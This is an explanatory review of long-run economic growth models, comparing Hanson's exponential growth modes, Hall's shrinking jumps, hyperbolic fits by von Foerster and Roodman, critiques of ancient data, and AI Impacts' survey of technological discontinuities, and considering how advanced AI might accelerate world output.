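*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) treats economic history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grew at a roughly constant exponential rate. Economists have direct estimates of world output only for the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long estimated earlier output from population. Until recently most people lived near subsistence, so output per person hardly changed and total output grew about as fast as the population.

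De Long's oldest figures came from a single forty-year-old source. Hanson replaced them with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Only two of his 54 data points are earlier than 10,000 BC, so there is very little evidence for the growth rate of the hunting era.

Hanson fitted these data in two ways. The simpler fit adds four exponential curves. His preferred fit combines three curves, two at a time, with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a controls how abruptly a new mode takes over from an old one. Setting a = 1 gives ordinary addition, a higher value makes the change sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change to farming and a = 0.094 for the change to industry.

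| Growth mode | Doubling time, preferred fit | Doubling time, sum of exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed mode, from 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

Hanson predicts the next growth mode by assuming that growth will speed up by about as much as it did before. In the preferred fit, output doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Output under hunting doubled 152 times as fast as the maximum size of animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these three factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

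The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range, from less than three weeks to four years. Its average error is 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the preferred fit, so the two fit the data almost equally well. The narrow range of one to three weeks therefore comes mostly from the choice of formula. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early announcement of the work, gave a range of one month to four years.

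Hanson tested both fits by using only the data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. World output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The preferred fit predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the change to industry 40 years too late.

Later data also count against the preferred fit. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, which is consistent with the fit because it places the economy only halfway through the change to industry in 2020. But the fit still implies that output grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and output only doubled. The sum of exponentials implies 2.4-fold growth, which is closer but still too high.

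In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson notes that the economy doubles about every 15 years and expects growth to become 60 to 250 times as fast. He says the economy would then double every week to a month, but those factors imply a doubling time of three weeks to three months.

Past accelerations are less useful for predicting when the next one will come. Hanson counts nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make the next change overdue. But brain size doubled 16 times, and if the industrial mode also lasts for 16 doublings, the change would come around 2075.

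The change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry took a few centuries, in each case less time than the economy had previously needed to double. The next change might therefore take less than 15 years. Hanson calculates that if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the speed of growth, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Two years later, it might have grown a million-fold.

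### Hall's smaller jump

In the second Foresight Institute essay, Hall accepts that growth became about 250 times as fast with farming and 60 times as fast with industry, but finds a third jump of that size hard to believe. He thinks the growth rate depends on the feedback that drives it. Farmers could live in towns, store food and trade more, and factories could make machines for other factories. Hall therefore asks how fast the economy would grow if minds could make other minds.

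Hall notes that the number of scientific papers has doubled every 15 years since the 1700s, long before the economy grew that fast. Hall speculates that a new way of handling information grows quickly first, and the physical economy later reaches the same growth rate. Computers and the internet have doubled roughly every year, so the economy might eventually do the same. Hall calls this "a shot in the dark", because nobody can measure how fast early writing and tallying spread before agriculture.

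Hall also objects that a series of equally large jumps would lead to infinite growth in a finite time. If each mode lasts ten doublings and is 100 times as fast as the last, it takes a hundredth of the time, so infinitely many modes would fit into a finite period. To avoid this, he assumes that the jumps shrink by a factor of four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15. A 15-fold jump would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one, which matches the guess from computing. He expects the change to take about a decade and to happen in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s.

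Two jumps can't establish that the series is declining. The second looks smaller partly because Hall uses a doubling time of 15 years for the industrial economy. Hanson's preferred fit has a doubling time of 6.3 years, which makes the jumps 152, 246 and 144, starting with the one from brains to hunting. Growth can also stay finite even if the next jump isn't smaller. Hanson doesn't assume that the series continues forever, and expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next change.

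Even if Hall's series is right, the economy could eventually double faster than once a year. The jump after the 15-fold one would be about fourfold, which would shorten the doubling time to three months. If the yearly-doubling mode lasted ten doublings, as the industrial mode has so far, that jump would come after only ten years.

The match with computing is also less close now. If the economy grew as fast as the price-performance of recent AI chips, it would double every 21 months instead of every year.

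### Continuous acceleration

Other researchers see one continuous acceleration in the same history instead of a few separate modes. Their equation is

dy/dt = sy^(1+B)

where y is population or output and s is a constant. Growth is hyperbolic if B is above zero.

In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues used this equation to predict that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, they fitted it to 24 population estimates. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and the formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Its predictions stayed roughly right until the 1990s.

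The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) adds that von Foerster expected social or ecological limits to hold population down. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The curve had fitted 2,000 years of data but began to fail within a decade of the prediction, although the error took another 20 years or more to show in the total population.

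The usual explanation for the long acceleration is that more people have more ideas. Better ideas about farming made it possible to feed more people, who came up with still more ideas. Unlike a field, an idea can be used by everyone at once, so one discovery can raise output everywhere. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer combined this explanation with population estimates going back a million years.

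*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates accelerating growth with a simple economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. After a generation of investment, it has two units of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy can therefore invest four times as much in the next generation, which raises each input from two units to six. Output then grows ninefold, to 36.

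This feedback can accelerate growth even if ideas get harder to find. Erdil and colleagues estimated that the returns to research for American productivity are only about 0.25, far too low for research alone to sustain acceleration. But a richer economy can also invest in more machines and skills, and for most of history it also supported more people. Each of these can raise output, which can fund further research.

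*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, to the same equation. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the equation gives B = 0.55, which means that each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the last. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a margin of 16 years. Roodman takes this as a sign that growth could become very fast, not as a literal forecast. New ideas take time to spread, and this delay alone would prevent infinite output.

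The model fits the long-run data well, but two periods stand out. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 fell in roughly the top 5% of simulated histories. Growth was also unusually fast in the periods ending in 1870 and 1913, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was more than a random fluctuation around a smooth trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. The curve that reaches infinity in 2047 was rising by about 6.6% a year in 2019, while actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%.

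The most likely reason for the slowdown is that richer people had fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people who could come up with ideas. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that this limit might not apply if machines could replace human labour. A richer economy could then build more AI workers, and growth might accelerate again.

But population may not be the whole explanation. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at a fairly steady average of 1.7% a year. Roodman notes that standard growth models produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate. Without a good explanation of why growth has been steady, we can't be confident about whether AI would change it. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*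 argues that 120 years of steady growth isn't enough evidence to rule out another increase in the growth rate.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. Philippon's earlier *Additive Growth* (2023) finds that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If this is right, percentage growth normally declines, and acceleration comes from rare increases in the yearly amount, whose size nobody can extrapolate.

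### How much the ancient data can show

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) questioned the evidence for continuous acceleration. Many estimates of ancient population are little better than guesses. Garfinkel notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15%.

In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel reports fitting the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700. The plausible values of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so steady exponential growth (B = 0) fits the data acceptably. He adds that the data are too unreliable for this result to matter much either way. He thinks growth probably differed between foraging, farming and industrial societies because they worked so differently. For example, foragers who kept moving could accumulate little capital, while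 farmers could clear land and breed better crops and animals.

A commenter, Paul, replied with a calculation that needs only rough data. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would already have grown about 13,000-fold by AD 1. Estimates of early populations aren't nearly uncertain enough to allow this, so growth must have sped up before industrialization. But the result depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which Paul considers much more plausible.

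Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. He also objected that critics of the hyperbola rarely specify how large and how random the errors in a rival model may be, so nobody can say which model fits better. The second objection applies to Hanson, whose two fits each use eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points. Hanson reports that the best hyperbola has an average error of 10%, far worse than either of his fits, but a formula with more adjustable numbers usually fits more closely.

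Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. He doubts that this makes a future explosion less likely, because Hanson's series of ever faster growth modes, if it continued, would also lead to infinity.

The dispute over ancient data therefore matters less than it might seem for estimating a maximum speed. Growth is far faster today than in earlier eras, whether it accelerated smoothly or in jumps, and neither account gives a reason to think today's rate is the highest possible.

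### Sudden jumps in single technologies

World output combines thousands of technologies, so it could grow smoothly even if many of them improved suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a technology had been improving by two units a year, a sudden gain of 200 units counted as 100 years of progress. If five years had passed since the last measurement, the technology was 95 years ahead of its trend.

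The researchers studied 38 trends in about 21 areas. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of which were worth at least a century. Many of these trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much, but ten events caused a clear jump of more than a century. Eight of them were:

| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
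| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
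| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The other two were the second transatlantic telegraph and the George Washington Bridge.

About 32% of the trends contained a clear jump of this size. The researchers had looked for technologies likely to have jumped, so they treat 32% as a rough upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate study of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12. Its author guesses that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 8% of the total.

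Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how steady improvement can cause a sudden jump. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Planes gained speed and range over the next 16 years, until one crossed nonstop at about four times the speed of the best liner. AI research could similarly speed up suddenly if AI systems became steadily better at most tasks but couldn't replace a researcher until they had mastered the last few.

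Jumps were much more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people wanted from the technology. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. Similarly, a sudden gain on one AI test doesn't necessarily mean an equally sudden gain in useful research.

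The survey's two AI trends were the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition up to AlexNet in 2012. Neither had a jump worth ten years of progress. This is weaker evidence against sudden progress in AI than it sounds, because AI improves so quickly. METR's time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, so a jump worth ten years would be a factor of ten billion. A sudden thousandfold increase would count as only three years of progress.

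The changes in growth rates may be more relevant to a speed ceiling. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. A ceiling based on the earlier growth rate would have been far too low for decades.

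Ships are an example of acceleration that stopped. The size of British warships followed a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of its time, instead of 400. But its owners never filled its cargo holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for 40 years. A hyperbola that fits a technology's past growth well can stop fitting once people have no use for more of it.

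### World output can lag behind AI

AI could improve faster than the economy's maximum growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, notes that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person had doubled about every 35 years. Most products need many inputs, so a huge improvement in one may have little overall effect. For example, making electricity almost free to generate would have only a small effect at first, because customers mostly pay for its delivery.

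An AI sector would also have to become large before its growth noticeably affected the growth of world output. Suppose it starts at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. In the first year it adds about 0.1 percentage points to economic growth. After about seven years, the sector has grown more than a hundredfold and makes up 10% of the economy. A takeoff lasting a few months could be over before economic statistics showed anything unusual.

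World output could also accelerate after AI stopped becoming more capable. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues that machines able to do most mental work only as well as people would be enough to cause this. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and factories could produce machine workers far faster than families and schools can raise human ones. The economy might then double every few months.
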